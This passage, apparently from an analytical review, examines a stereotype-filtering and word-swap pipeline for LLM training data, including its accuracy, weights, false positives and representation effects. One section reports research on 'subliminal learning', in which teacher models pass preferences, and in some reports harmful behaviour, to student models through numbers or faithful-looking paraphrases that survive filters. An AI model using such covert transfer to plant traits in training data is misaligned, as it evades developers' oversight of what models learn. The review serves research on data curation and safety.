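Accuracy rose strongly as the researchers increased the number of worked examples in the prompt from one to six. Adding three more examples, which cover unusual cases, reduced accuracy slightly, but the researchers kept them so that the prompt would work on a wider range of text. They do not mention a separate set of sentences for developing the prompt. If they chose its wording and examples using the final test sentences, the reported accuracies are somewhat too high.

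### When the whole sentence affects the label

One error is directly relevant to the argument for asking models narrow questions. The prompt asks only for the connotation of the label, but the models often judged the tone of the whole sentence. This surprised the researchers, because language models are usually good at judging tone.

Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 score of 86% on neutral labels but only 20% on negative ones, and GPT-4 scored only 29% on negative labels. None of the five models correctly identified any positive labels, though the test may have contained few or none.

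Such mistakes can lead to differential error. If a corpus contains more insults about one group than about another, the model will more often label the more insulted group's ordinary name as negative. Sentences about that group then look more stereotyped on this question, even though the answer was supposed to be independent of what the sentences claim.

A developer could avoid this by sending the model only the extracted label, such as "the women", in a separate request, so that the rest of the sentence can't affect its answer. The model would then miss some insults that depend on context, such as "ladies" addressed to a men's football team, but these are probably rarer than negative sentences with neutral labels.

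Errors of this kind could differ between groups without anyone noticing. When Llama 3.3 70B coded CrowS-Pairs, it found generic labels, nouns and enduring characteristics more often in sentences about race than in those about gender. The crowd workers may have written about race and gender differently, or the model may make different errors on the two kinds of sentence. The researchers had human answers for both kinds, so they could have compared the model's accuracy on each.

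### Problems with the reference answers

Some of the models' apparent mistakes may be errors in the reference answers. Görge and colleagues print the human coding of 26 sentences, and several entries conflict with the prompt.

The annotators coded the connotation of all 26 labels as neutral, including "the respected CEO" and "excellent electrical engineer". The prompt defines a positive label as one that praises, and its worked examples count "these English gentlemen" as positive. By that definition, a model could reasonably call "the respected CEO" positive, but it would have lost a point for doing so. The CEO and engineer labels also don't name a race or gender.

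Abstract wording causes a similar problem. The prompt says that inability is abstract, and the annotators coded "Women don't know how to drive" as abstract, but they coded a sentence that begins "Asians cant drive" as concrete. For "Women can't drive in the rain", the prompt and the closest human example give different answers, and a model could follow either. This unclear rule partly explains the low accuracy on this question.

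At least one annotation for the question about explanations conflicts with the prompt, and this problem matters more for the theory. An explanation is supposed to weaken a stereotype because it points to circumstances, such as a rough day. In "He is aggressive as he is male", the reason given is the group itself, so the prompt's rule is to code the sentence as having no explanation. But the annotators recorded an explanation in "He did not think he would get sunburn because he was black", which makes an appeal to someone's race count as evidence against a stereotype.

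The two annotators agreed almost perfectly despite these inconsistencies (kappa = 0.96), so two people can learn to apply the categories in the same way. But they may not have followed the written definitions, and the definitions may not match the theory.

### What the questions leave out

Görge and colleagues deliberately left out negation and irony, two of the better-studied biases in the framework, to keep the answers objective.

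People who expect refuse collectors to be stupid tend to describe a clever one as "not stupid" instead of "smart", which still brings the stereotype to mind. Beukeboom, Burgers and colleagues (2019), in *The Negation Bias in Stereotype Maintenance*, found this pattern in all five languages they tested. A program can easily find the word "not", but deciding how it affects a stereotype is harder. "Women are bad drivers" and "Women are not bad drivers" get identical answers to all nine questions. The theory gives some reason to treat them alike, since both link women with bad driving, but a filter that deletes the denial removes an argument against the stereotype. In their later paper on the full pipeline, Görge and colleagues name negated stereotypes as one cause of its many false positives.

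Similarly, the ironic remark "What a neat person", said about someone with a messy room, reminds the listener that the speaker expected neatness. Metaphor Lab's *Paper on Irony Bias in Communication Research* reports three experiments in which people considered irony more appropriate for behaviour that contradicted a stereotype than for behaviour that fitted it. A model that processes one sentence at a time usually can't detect such irony because it lacks the context, such as the messy room.

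The questions are also written for sentences that make statements. Beukeboom, Burgers and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical Questions*, studied how stereotypes about a conversation partner affect the topics people choose and the questions they ask. If interviewers regularly ask female scientists how they manage with the children and male scientists about their results, the transcripts contain a stereotype even though nobody states it.

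The choice of topic raises the same problem in ordinary statements. Beukeboom and Burgers cite research finding that American sports announcers more often praised Black players for athleticism and white players for intelligence and character. "He's incredibly quick" is harmless on its own, and only a count across many broadcasts reveals the pattern. The pipeline isn't meant to find such implicit stereotypes, but a corpus can pass every sentence-level check and still contain many of them.

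Other languages would need different questions. In English, a plural without an article usually signals a generic statement, so "women" and "the women" get different answers. French uses "les femmes" for both, and only the context shows whether a sentence is about women in general. In Spanish, "los viejos" (old people) is an adjective used as a noun, so the question about grammatical form is harder to answer. The test sentences were in English and reflected American stereotypes, as Görge and colleagues acknowledge. A stereotype about a caste or a region might have the same grammar, but the model would first have to recognise the group's label.

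### Grammar or social association

Pita (2026), in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, argues that agreement with human coders shows that a model is reliable but not that it applied the theory. The model may have relied on a surface feature that usually accompanies the right answer. For example, it might label "can't drive" an enduring characteristic in a sentence about women because the sentence matches a familiar stereotype, but label the same words situational in a sentence about pilots.

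Pita supports this with experiments on other tasks. McCoy and colleagues trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models mostly predicted yes when the two sentences shared most of their words. On examples designed to make this shortcut fail, their accuracy fell below 10%, compared with 97% for experts. Those models were much smaller than today's, but their high scores on ordinary examples gave no sign of the problem.

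In another experiment, Min and colleagues replaced the answers in a prompt's worked examples with random ones, and performance fell by at most 5%. The examples had helped the models apply what they had already learned but had added little to it. The gain that Görge and colleagues got from more examples could have the same cause. Their examples may have shown the model what kind of task it faced, but not where the line between abstract and concrete lies. They could check this by scrambling the answers in their own examples.

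The prompt can also change whether a model applies a label too rarely or too often. In one study that Pita cites, GPT-4 answered a separate yes-or-no question about each of several moral values and found only 15% of the comments that people had coded as appealing to authority. In another, GPT-4 was given all the values at once and applied the authority label far too often. At most 19% of those labels were right. The Fraunhofer prompt puts eleven questions together, so its error rates may not carry over to other arrangements.

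Pita's remedy resembles the Fraunhofer design. People break a concept into small questions based on its theory, the model quotes the words that support each answer, and a stated rule combines the answers. Görge and colleagues also use questions and a rule, but their model copies out only the label and the description, not the word that made the description abstract. If it had to quote that word, a reviewer could see whether it had relied on "can't" or on no particular word. Pita has not yet published a full test of the method, and concedes that a process people can inspect may still be the wrong one.

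The Fraunhofer task requires the model to rely on some social associations. According to the prompt, names can indicate race and gender, and a worked example treats "Shaniqua" as a category label. Even to answer the first question, the model has to use what it has learned about who has which name. Törnberg found that models also associate names with character traits. Of 19 models, 17 rated people with Asian names as more intelligent than people with white names, and 18 rated them as less confident. He did not ask about grammar, but a name that the model identifies as a label could also affect its answers to the other questions.

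### Newer models

GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 are old by late-2026 standards. Studies of newer models in this area use coding schemes other than the SCSC questions, but several test whether models can apply categories that researchers define in writing.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with human coders on texts from three earlier studies. When given the original detailed instructions, the more capable models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, but weaker models did not do so consistently.

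Careful definitions still make a difference. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how language models react when a user pushes back, had six models code 198 conversations. With an earlier set of rules, their agreement with the author's labels ranged from kappa 0.68 to 0.81, and with the full codebook it rose to between 0.84 and 0.91. The author also wrote the codebook, so the models may have learned one person's interpretation very well. When a model tried to write its own codebook, it proposed 34 categories, several of which failed a later reliability check.

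In the Fraunhofer results, large models did well on grammatical form and much worse on abstract wording. This fits research cited in *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), in which the clarity, concreteness and objectivity of a category predicted GPT-4's accuracy better than the number of categories did. A clearer definition of "abstract" might therefore help more than a shorter list of questions.

Models that are better at classifying the wording of stereotypes don't necessarily make weaker stereotyped associations themselves. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested seven models on Straattaal, a way of speaking that young people from several ethnic backgrounds share in Dutch cities. The models matched words with names, and the researchers measured how closely the matches followed ethnic stereotypes. Newer models such as Claude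 Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 showed the strongest bias, while Qwen3-30B showed very little.

Bias increased further when the prompt named the ethnic groups and language varieties, and it nearly reached the maximum for some of the larger models. The Fraunhofer prompt also names race and gender, because the model needs to know which labels to look for. Unlike identifying a noun, matching words with names invites associations, so the effect on grammatical questions could be much smaller, but it still needs to be measured.

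Sentences that differ only in the group they mention would make it possible to check a model's classifications without any human coding, because their grammar is the same. A model that classifies "can't drive in the rain" as abstract when it describes women and concrete when it describes men must be wrong about one of them.

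## Turning the model's answers into decisions to remove sentences

In the Fraunhofer pipeline, code turns Llama's answers about wording into a score and deletes sentences that score above a threshold. This gives the language models less freedom than asking one of them what to delete, but the filter still removes a lot of harmless text.

### One sentence through the filter

A writer in Small Heap, the test corpus, claims that "men are only interested in sex" and have no interest in raising children. Code finds "men" on the gender list and marks the sentence as relevant. It skips sentences of more than 47 tokens, so stereotypes in long sentences stay in the data. Qwen2.5-7B then gets the sentence, together with the one before it, and answers six questions:

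1. Does the sentence have a category label for gender, race, age or religion?
2. What is the label?
3. Does the sentence reflect beliefs that people hold about the group, or does it state facts?
4. What information does it give about the group?
5. Does this information concern probable behaviour, features or traits?
6. Does the sentence contain a stereotype?

The code acts only on Qwen's last answer. The earlier questions are meant to lead Qwen to it step by step. Görge and colleagues wanted this screening to miss as few stereotypes as possible and relied on the next step to filter out false alarms.

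Llama 3.3 70B then answered the ten questions. By the prompt's definitions, "men" is a noun for a whole group, and the sentence describes a lasting, negative characteristic. The sentence scored 0.86, above the full run's threshold of 0.626, so code removed it.

### Where the weights come from

Görge and colleagues fitted the weights to human judgments from *Quantifying Stereotypes in Language* (Liu, 2024). Liu took 2,976 sentences, nearly all of them stereotypes, from CrowS-Pairs and a similar collection called StereoSet. Two annotators saw four sentences at a time and picked the most and the least stereotypical, a method called best-worst scaling. Each answer gives the order of five of the six possible pairs of sentences. If A is the most stereotypical and D the least, only the order of B and C is unknown.

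The annotators worked through 8,799 sets of four sentences, so each sentence came up about twelve times. An algorithm turned the comparisons into a score between −1 and 1 for each sentence. Scores based on one annotator's choices had a correlation of 0.90 with scores based on the other's. That is close agreement, but between only two people, and Liu concedes that the heavy workload may have affected the quality of their judgments.

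In February 2025, Görge and colleagues rescaled these scores and used them as the target of a linear regression:

$$\hat{s} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_1 + \dots + \beta_n A_n.$$

Each $A_i$ is 1 if the sentence has a certain feature, such as a noun as its label, and 0 if it doesn't. The weights $\beta_i$ are the values that bring the prediction $\hat{s}$ closest to the human scores. A sentence without a category label gets 0.

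The paper's appendix lists 26 sentences with their scores. Comparing sentences that differ in one answer shows how much most answers change the score in this February version.

| Change in wording | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| One person → a subset of the group | +0.032 |
| One person → the whole group | +0.060 |
| Name, pronoun or adjective → noun | +0.016 |
| One-time behaviour → lasting characteristic | +0.038 |
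| Concrete → abstract description | +0.001 |
| No explanation → explanation | −0.055 |

The baseline score is 0.514, for a sentence that concretely describes one person's behaviour on one occasion, labels the person with a name or pronoun, and gives no explanation. "Women can't drive in the rain" scores 0.629, which is the baseline plus 0.060, 0.016, 0.038 and 0.001. "For once, Anna hit the kerb because it was raining" scores 0.459, because its explanation lowers the baseline by 0.055.

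Llama was wrong most often about whether a description is abstract or concrete, but that answer hardly affects the score. The December pipeline no longer includes the question about explanations, even though the presence of an explanation has one of the largest effects on the score.

The researchers also dropped signal words such as "always". The theory predicts that these words raise the score, but in the first fit they lowered it, and the researchers suspected that their data had too few examples. They then described the remaining weights as strong confirmation of their approach because all of them matched the theory. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since they had just removed the feature that didn't match.

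A bigger problem is that the regression was fitted only on stereotypes. It can estimate which of two stereotypes people would find stronger, but it had no harmless sentences to learn from, and the pipeline uses its score to separate real stereotypes from Qwen's false alarms. The December version was retrained on 142 sentences about gender, race and religion instead of the original 98, and the pipeline applies the same weights to age.

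### How large an error of 0.07 is

Görge and colleagues tested the February score on 483 further sentences from CrowS-Pairs. On average, it differed from the human score by 0.07. After rescaling, the human scores cover only about 0.35 to 0.70, so the average error is a fifth of their range.

On the 26 sentences in the appendix, the February formula does only slightly better than giving every sentence the same score. Its average error is 0.069, even with human answers to the questions, compared with 0.079 for giving every sentence 0.59. The researchers may have picked some of these sentences to illustrate disagreements, and they report a lower error of 0.05 for the regression as a whole. Even so, the wording of a sentence explains only part of how people ranked it.

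The researchers accept this. They argue that people's rankings also reflect how harmful a claim is, which grammar can't capture, and that the rankings are sometimes hard to explain. Liu's annotators gave "Black people will steal anything" a score of 0.680. They gave a sentence calling all Black people thugs 0.537, less than the 0.608 they gave "Blacks don't get into nature very much."

The December pipeline stretches this range to run from 0 to 1, which makes every error nearly three times as large. If the retrained version is about as accurate as the old one, a typical error is now 0.2. A sentence that should score 0.55 could easily get 0.75 and be removed.

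### Separating beliefs from facts

The third question Qwen answers, whether a sentence reflects beliefs about a group or "descriptive true statements", only loosely fits the rule about narrow tasks, because Qwen can't answer it from grammar alone. One sentence in Small Heap reports a study in *Psychological Science* which found that women whose partners had similar immune-system genes were less satisfied sexually and more likely to cheat. Qwen and Llama treated this as a stereotype, with a score of 0.72, but Görge and colleagues list it as a false positive. Without the reference to a study, the same claim would look like a prejudice about women. Qwen can't look the study up, so it has to rely on how plausible the claim seems and whether the sentence sounds scientific.

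Errors in the other direction are harder to notice. Qwen learned from the web, so it might treat the stereotypes that appear most often there as general knowledge. This doesn't seem to happen often, since Qwen missed only about four of 30 stereotypes in the researchers' test on real text. But four is too few to tell whether the misses have anything in common.

The February paper proposed a narrower screening that would keep any sentence that has a category label and describes the group's behaviour or characteristics. Qwen's answers to the first and fifth questions already cover this, so code could use those two answers and ignore the verdict. Llama would then have to process many more sentences, which would take more compute, but the screening would no longer depend on the small model's judgement of what is true.

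### The question about sentiment

In December, Görge and colleagues added the question about whether a description is negative, neutral or positive, although they had warned in February that it went beyond linguistics and could introduce model bias. They argue that a question about content still follows the theory because the SCSC framework covers the content of stereotypes as well as their form. They also wanted the scores to agree better with human rankings.

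The new question probably does improve the agreement, but that doesn't necessarily mean it helps to identify stereotypes. Liu trained small classifiers on the human scores and applied them to film reviews. More negative reviews got higher stereotype scores. Many film reviews don't mention a social group, so the classifiers may have learned to treat negativity as a sign of a stereotype. If the human scores partly measure negativity, a question about negativity will predict them well even if it doesn't help to identify stereotypes.

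The defence also does not address the February warning. The framework may justify asking about content, but it can't guarantee that a model will rate the same content equally for every group. A model might label "goes to church every Sunday" positive and "goes to the mosque every Friday" neutral. If so, otherwise identical sentences about Muslims would get higher scores. This is a realistic concern because, in Törnberg's experiments, models gave different answers to simple questions about texts that differed only in dialect or name.

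If negative content raises the score, as the researchers intended, flattering stereotypes are more likely to stay in the data. "Women are natural carers" would score lower than "Women are too emotional to lead", although both generalize about women.

### Results against other detectors

Görge and colleagues compared their filter with three existing tools. ALBERT-V2 is a small classifier trained to recognise stereotypes. Llama Guard 3 8B is Meta's model for detecting unsafe prompts and replies. Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores online comments, and the researchers used its score for attacks on someone's identity.

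They tested all of them on 237 simple sentences from StereoSet and 134 sentences from Small Heap. People had labelled eight of the Small Heap sentences "very stereotyping" and 23 "somewhat stereotyping". The last two columns of the table are reconstructed from the published percentages, which fit 30 stereotypes rather than the 31 people labelled.

| Method | StereoSet: accuracy | Small Heap: accuracy | Small Heap: macro F1 | Stereotypes caught (of 30) | False alarms (of 104) |
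|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's screening alone | 93.4% | 68.7% | 65.6% | 26 | 38 |
| Screening and scoring | 93.1% | 79.9% | 72.0% | 18 | 15 |
| ALBERT-V2 | 93.4% | 58.2% | 55.7% | 23 | 49 |
| Llama Guard | 76.5% | 68.7% | 53.8% | 8 | 20 |
| Perspective API | 83.7% | 67.2% | 63.6% | 24 | 38 |

On StereoSet, the weighted score didn't help. The best threshold was 0, which in effect switches the score off. ALBERT-V2 did as well as Qwen there because its training data included StereoSet, but its accuracy fell to 58.2% on real text. Good results on invented sentences are therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will work on a corpus.

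On real text, scoring cut false alarms from 38 to 15 but also let eight more stereotypes through. The combined filter caught 18 of the 30 stereotypes, and nearly half of the sentences it flagged were harmless or contained another kind of harmful language.

The combined filter's accuracy is 79.9%, only slightly better than that of a filter that never flags anything. If both grades of stereotype count as positive, 103 of the 134 sentences are negative, so never flagging anything is right 76.9% of the time, more often than any other method in the table. The combined filter is clearly the best of the five by macro F1, on which never flagging anything scores only about 43%.

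The comparison is a little unfair to Llama Guard and Perspective API, which look for hatred rather than stereotypes. The annotators found other kinds of harmful language in 25 of the sentences without stereotypes, and a tool that correctly flags one of those is scored as making an error. Many stereotypes are also polite, so a tool that detects attacks isn't designed to flag them.

The sample isn't typical of the corpus either. Stereotypes are rare, so the researchers ran four models (ALBERT-V2, Llama Guard, Qwen and Llama 3.3) on 10,000 random sentences and chose the sample based on how many models flagged each sentence. Qwen's screening flagged nearly half of the final sample but only 6.6% of the relevant sentences in the full corpus, so the error rates in the table don't apply to ordinary text.

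Nobody will be able to repeat the whole comparison once Perspective API shuts down, which will happen after 31 December 2026 according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Many other studies have relied on the service, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) discusses what its closure means for research.

### Choosing the threshold

The combined filter reached 79.9% with a threshold of 0.69, which the researchers chose because it worked best on those same 134 sentences. A threshold chosen this way partly fits chance features of the sample, so the filter would probably do somewhat worse on new text. The researchers also tuned Perspective API's threshold this way. Qwen's screening has no threshold to tune, so part of the improvement from 68.7% to 79.9% may come from the tuning.

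Görge and colleagues then had people label 150 more sentences, all of which mention age and had passed Qwen's screening. The best threshold was 0.63, with a macro F1 of 60.1%. They point out that 0.63 is close to the earlier threshold of 0.69, but they again chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to evaluate it. Applying 0.69 unchanged to the new sentences would have properly tested the earlier result.

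For the age sentences, precision rose most at the lowest threshold above zero, where it reached 60%, compared with 62% at the best threshold. The researchers attribute the early gain to dropping sentences that have no category label or don't describe a group's traits or behaviour. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from Llama's basic check that someone is describing a group, and very little from the weights.

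No threshold suits every developer. Macro F1 gives equal weight to stereotypes and to everything else, but a developer who mainly wants to keep text about small groups should set the threshold higher and accept missing more stereotypes.

### What the full run removed

For the full run on Small Heap, Görge and colleagues used a threshold of 0.626. Qwen flagged 36,681 of the 555,767 sentences that mentioned a group by gender, age or religion. After scoring, code removed 15,645 of the flagged sentences, or 2.8% of the 555,767. If the false alarm share matched that in the test on 134 sentences, about 7,000 of the removals would be mistakes. This estimate is rough because the test sample was unusual and the full run used a lower threshold.

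The researchers print seven of the flagged sentences, and three of these have almost the same score:

- "he's a muslim somali immigrant" (0.723), which they count as a false positive;
- the report on women and their partners' genes (0.72), also a false positive;
- a remark that the stereotype of the Italian mother cooking pasta was not unusual for its time and place (0.72), which they count as correct.

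No threshold could remove the remark about Italian mothers and reliably keep the other two. A higher threshold wouldn't keep every harmless sentence either. Another false positive, in which a woman says that a certain group includes racist, sexist and Islamophobic people, scored 0.99.

Some of the removals that the researchers consider correct are also debatable. For example, a sentence about how people who hear the word "muslim" automatically think of terrorists scored 0.99, though it may well be a complaint about prejudice. The researchers deliberately count quoted stereotypes as stereotypes, because quoting one can still spread it. As a result, the filter also deletes text in which people describe prejudice or object to it.

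The mistake with the sentence about the Somali man is simpler. The sentence says he is a Muslim Somali immigrant but makes no claim about Muslims, Somalis or immigrants in general. Qwen's question about beliefs and facts should have prevented the mistake. Llama's questions then made it worse, because the prompt treats phrases like "a black girl" as generic. If Llama took "a muslim somali immigrant" as the label, it would have coded that phrase as a generic noun, like "men". The questions about form don't distinguish saying that someone belongs to a group from making a claim about what the group is like.

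### How removals change who is mentioned

Görge and colleagues consider the high rate of false positives acceptable for now, since removing too many sentences doesn't hinder the reduction of stereotypes. That would be reasonable if the mistakes affected all groups equally. But the pipeline also aims for equal representation, and every harmless sentence it deletes about an underrepresented group makes that harder to achieve.

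Mistakes like the one about the Somali man are likely to affect minorities more, because writers often leave a majority identity unstated. In a largely Christian country, a journalist might introduce one man as "a dentist from Ohio" and another as "a Muslim dentist". Only the second names a religion, so the filter could mistake only that one for a statement about a religious group.

The filter removed 2.6% of the relevant sentences for gender, 3.4% for age and 7.8% for religion. Part of the difference may come from the text itself, because people usually mention religion only when it matters to what they are saying, whereas "he" and "she" appear in sentences about anything. The researchers don't report removals for each religion, so readers can't tell which one lost the most text.

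The effect could be large. The 1,705 sentences removed for religion would contain about 2,100 mentions if they were typical of the corpus. If half of those mentions were of Muslims, the corpus would lose about a fifth of its mentions of Muslims, and their share would fall from 19.7% to 17.2%. The researchers report the representation score for the original data and after the word swaps, but not in between, so readers couldn't use it to tell which step had caused the fall.

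Other researchers do compare the data before and after filtering. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) benchmarks seven filtering methods by counting the people named in web text by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin. It treats women from post-colonial countries as a separate group. The Fraunhofer pipeline handles one attribute at a time, so it would miss a loss that mainly affected Muslim women.

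*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) tested four filters for training data and three safety models, including the version of Llama Guard in the Fraunhofer comparison. The test used web sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. Llama Guard flagged 30.1% of those that mentioned women and 19.4% of those that mentioned men. It flagged 38.1% of those that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The word list used to filter the C4 corpus also flagged sentences that mentioned women more often than those that mentioned men (61.4% and 47.3%).

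These gaps don't prove that the tools make more mistakes about women, since web pages that mention women may contain more sexual advertising. But removing the flagged text leaves data that mentions women less often, whether or not the flags were correct. Two linguistics students judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that the safety models flagged and 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. The researchers had chosen many sentences on which the tools disagreed, so the tools' error rates on ordinary text are probably lower.

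## Rewriting text through limited word substitutions

After filtering out stereotypes, the Fraunhofer pipeline changes some of the remaining sentences so that they mention a different group. Görge and colleagues let the language model replace only the group words rather than rewrite the sentences freely, and experiments with free rewriting suggest that this restriction was justified.

### What free rewriting changes

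In *MBIAS*, Raza, Raval and Chatrath (2024) had GPT-4 freely rewrite about 8,500 texts from news sites and social media, with instructions to eliminate all bias, stereotyping and harm but keep the original message. Twelve volunteers checked the results and corrected them where necessary. The researchers then fine-tuned a small Mistral model on the pairs of original and rewritten texts.

Some of the published rewrites change the original's claim. "Migrants tend to send most of their earnings back home" became "Migrants contribute to economic diversity", which omits the point about sending money home. A complaint that technology is ruining people's lives became a remark that technology can both isolate and connect people. The complaint mentions no social group, so the rewrite removed an opinion rather than a prejudice. Raza and colleagues report that their model cut bias and toxicity by more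 than 30% in standard tests, but GPT-4 did most of the scoring and had also written the model's training examples.

Newer models change the meaning of a text even when people ask for much smaller changes. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, each with an expert's feedback and the student's own revision. Three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, revised the same drafts with the same feedback. Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

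The models also moved the essays in the same direction, towards support for self-driving cars. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons and that America was perhaps not ready. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The expert feedback covered content as well as grammar, so it may have prompted some of these changes, but the models generally changed the essays more without it.

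Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, reached a milder conclusion about meaning. They had three older models polish human writing, including Reddit stories and research abstracts from before ChatGPT. Similarity in meaning to the original was above 0.95, out of a maximum of 1, for 87% of the rewrites. But this measure compares whole texts, so a rewrite that keeps nearly all of a text's content can score high even if it reverses the text's position on a question. Style clearly became less varied, with the variance in writing complexity falling by 21% to 50%.

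In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), this narrowing moved both transcripts of people telling personal stories and written recollections towards the same polished style. Models removed contractions from the transcripts but added a few to the written recollections, which were already formal, so the narrowing doesn't simply make writing more formal. GPT-5.4 and Gemini also merged sentences, while Claude split them, so a corpus rewritten by one model would pick up that model's preferences.

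Rewriting can also hide where a writer comes from. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained classifiers to guess from a research abstract whether its writers were, for example, British, Japanese or French. On papers published up to 2015, one classifier recognised 56% of the British abstracts, but only 11% after GPT-4o had rewritten them. It recognised 70% of the American abstracts before rewriting and 77% after. The researchers take this as a sign that rewriting moves text towards American English.

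The published precision and recall imply that the classifier assigned about 114 of the 400 rewritten abstracts to American authors, up from 58 before rewriting, and about 86 to Korean authors, up from 47. GPT-4o is unlikely to have made British abstracts sound Korean, so part of the shift probably comes from how the classifier handles polished text. The evidence for the loss of British features is stronger than the evidence for a move towards American ones.

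Rewriting text for training data does not always reduce variety this much. *Recycling the Web* (2025) compared rewritten web documents with raw ones by counting the distinct pairs of neighbouring words in samples of equal length. The raw text had the most, and the rewritten text had only slightly fewer.

Developers can also train a model to stay closer to its source. *RePro* (2025) rewards a small rephrasing model for both quality and faithfulness. Without the faithfulness reward, the rewritten text was substantially less useful for training. Rewarding faithfulness alone wouldn't work either, because the model would learn to copy the page.

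### Subliminal learning

Even a faithful paraphrase can pass on a trait of the model that wrote it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on those numbers. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that the student chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers that had learned broadly harmful behaviour also passed it on, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with negative associations.

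Gisler and colleagues tested whether this also happens with paraphrases. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. They discarded every paraphrase that another model rated 0.95 or lower for faithfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and used a keyword filter to remove references to the animal. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared it with a version trained on paraphrases written without that instruction.

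The preference for dolphins rose by 19 points and for eagles by 11. The increase was only two to three points for elephants and wolves, and there was no clear effect for owls. In a second experiment, the teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased insults about dolphins, and the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points. Models did most of the checking for faithfulness, so some paraphrases may have contained hints that the checks missed.

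These results don't mean that every curating model passes on its traits in this way. The teachers were instructed to think about their animal all the time, and no ordinary curation prompt would include that instruction. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also notes that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. Gisler and colleagues tested only one model, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeated the paraphrase experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, and the student picked up the teacher's preference for tigers.

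In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) discuss a related experiment in which preferences passed between different models through answers to ordinary questions. The answers kept subtle traces of those preferences, which people and language models could often find by reading. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different models through numbers.

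The effect also depends on the training method. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model fixed and trains a small add-on, which can make only a limited number of kinds of change. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, and largely disappeared when they changed the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt from its training and in 13% without a prompt, compared with 9% before training.

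Feng and colleagues dispute that the effect is only an artifact of LoRA. They tuned the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, separately for each LoRA rank. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest LoRA add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. A student with all its weights trained did so only 3% of the time, but full training also passed on the preference when the dataset was far larger. Penalties that keep a model close to its original state strengthened the effect, although a developer might expect them to block unwanted traits.

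A sensible precaution is to curate text with a model unrelated to the one being trained, because subliminal learning is strongest when the two share a starting point. A model trained from scratch shares no starting point with its curating model. Görge and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Llama and Qwen models on text curated by other models from the same two families, so the conditions for subliminal learning were only partly present.

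### How the pipeline swaps words

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) leaves a model much less to decide. In its simplest form, it needs no language model, because code can replace a word such as "he" with "she". Two-sided CDA keeps both versions of the sentence, which can double the size of the dataset. One-sided CDA keeps only the new version.

Görge and colleagues first built a simple one-sided version, based on earlier methods, for comparison. It has a 50% chance of changing each sentence that mentions the largest group, and it chooses the new word at random from another group's list. For gender, software also identifies parts of speech, because "her" corresponds to "his" in "her book" but to "him" in "I saw her".

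Their own version, which they call grammar- and context-aware CDA, adds four controls:

1. Code skips any sentence that contains a number from 1000 to 2029, which might be a year, or one of 34 political and historical terms, such as "president", "vote", "war" or "died".
2. Code estimates how many sentences must change to bring the Demographic Representation score (DR) close to 0. With more than two groups, it divides the largest group's surplus evenly among the others.
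3. A language model chooses the replacement from the approved list in 80% of cases, to make the sentence sound natural. Code chooses at random in the other 20%, to keep some variety.
4. A language model compares the new sentence with the original and answers VALID or INVALID. An answer of INVALID means that it found a factual or grammatical error.

Limited word substitution gives much more control than free rewriting. A model that can choose between two wordings for every word in a 20-word sentence has $2^{20}$ possible outputs, or about a million. A model that can only replace "he" with a word from the list for women has 142, and most of those are ungrammatical. This leaves far less room for a model's style or hidden traits to enter the data, though no experiment has tested whether word swaps can cause subliminal learning.

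The first control keeps swaps from falsifying history. But news about governments, elections and wars probably mentions men more often than women, and the control leaves most of that imbalance in place. The pattern for years can also match ordinary quantities, as in "the factory employed 1200 men".

### Results for gender, age and religion

The researchers compared both versions on Small Heap. One person judged 100 randomly chosen sentences for each attribute, comparing the originals with the output of both methods.

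| | Sentences changed | DR before | DR after | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, simple CDA | 190,000 (38%) | 0.216 | 0.121 | 40% |
| Gender, with controls | 80,000 (16%) | 0.216 | 0.080 | 77% |
| Age, simple CDA | 18,000 (34%) | 0.355 | 0.054 | 23% |
| Age, with controls | 1,300 (2%) | 0.355 | 0.334 | 78% |
| Religion, simple CDA | 6,100 (30%) | 0.409 | 0.217 | 6% |
| Religion, with controls | 1,200 (6%) | 0.409 | 0.378 | 46% |

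The controls worked best for gender, where they raised correctness from 40% to 77% and reduced DR by 63%, compared with a 44% reduction for simple CDA. They also raised correctness for age and religion, but allowed so few swaps that DR fell by only 6% and 7%, respectively. Görge and colleagues write that their version is more than 70% correct, which is true for gender and age but not for religion.

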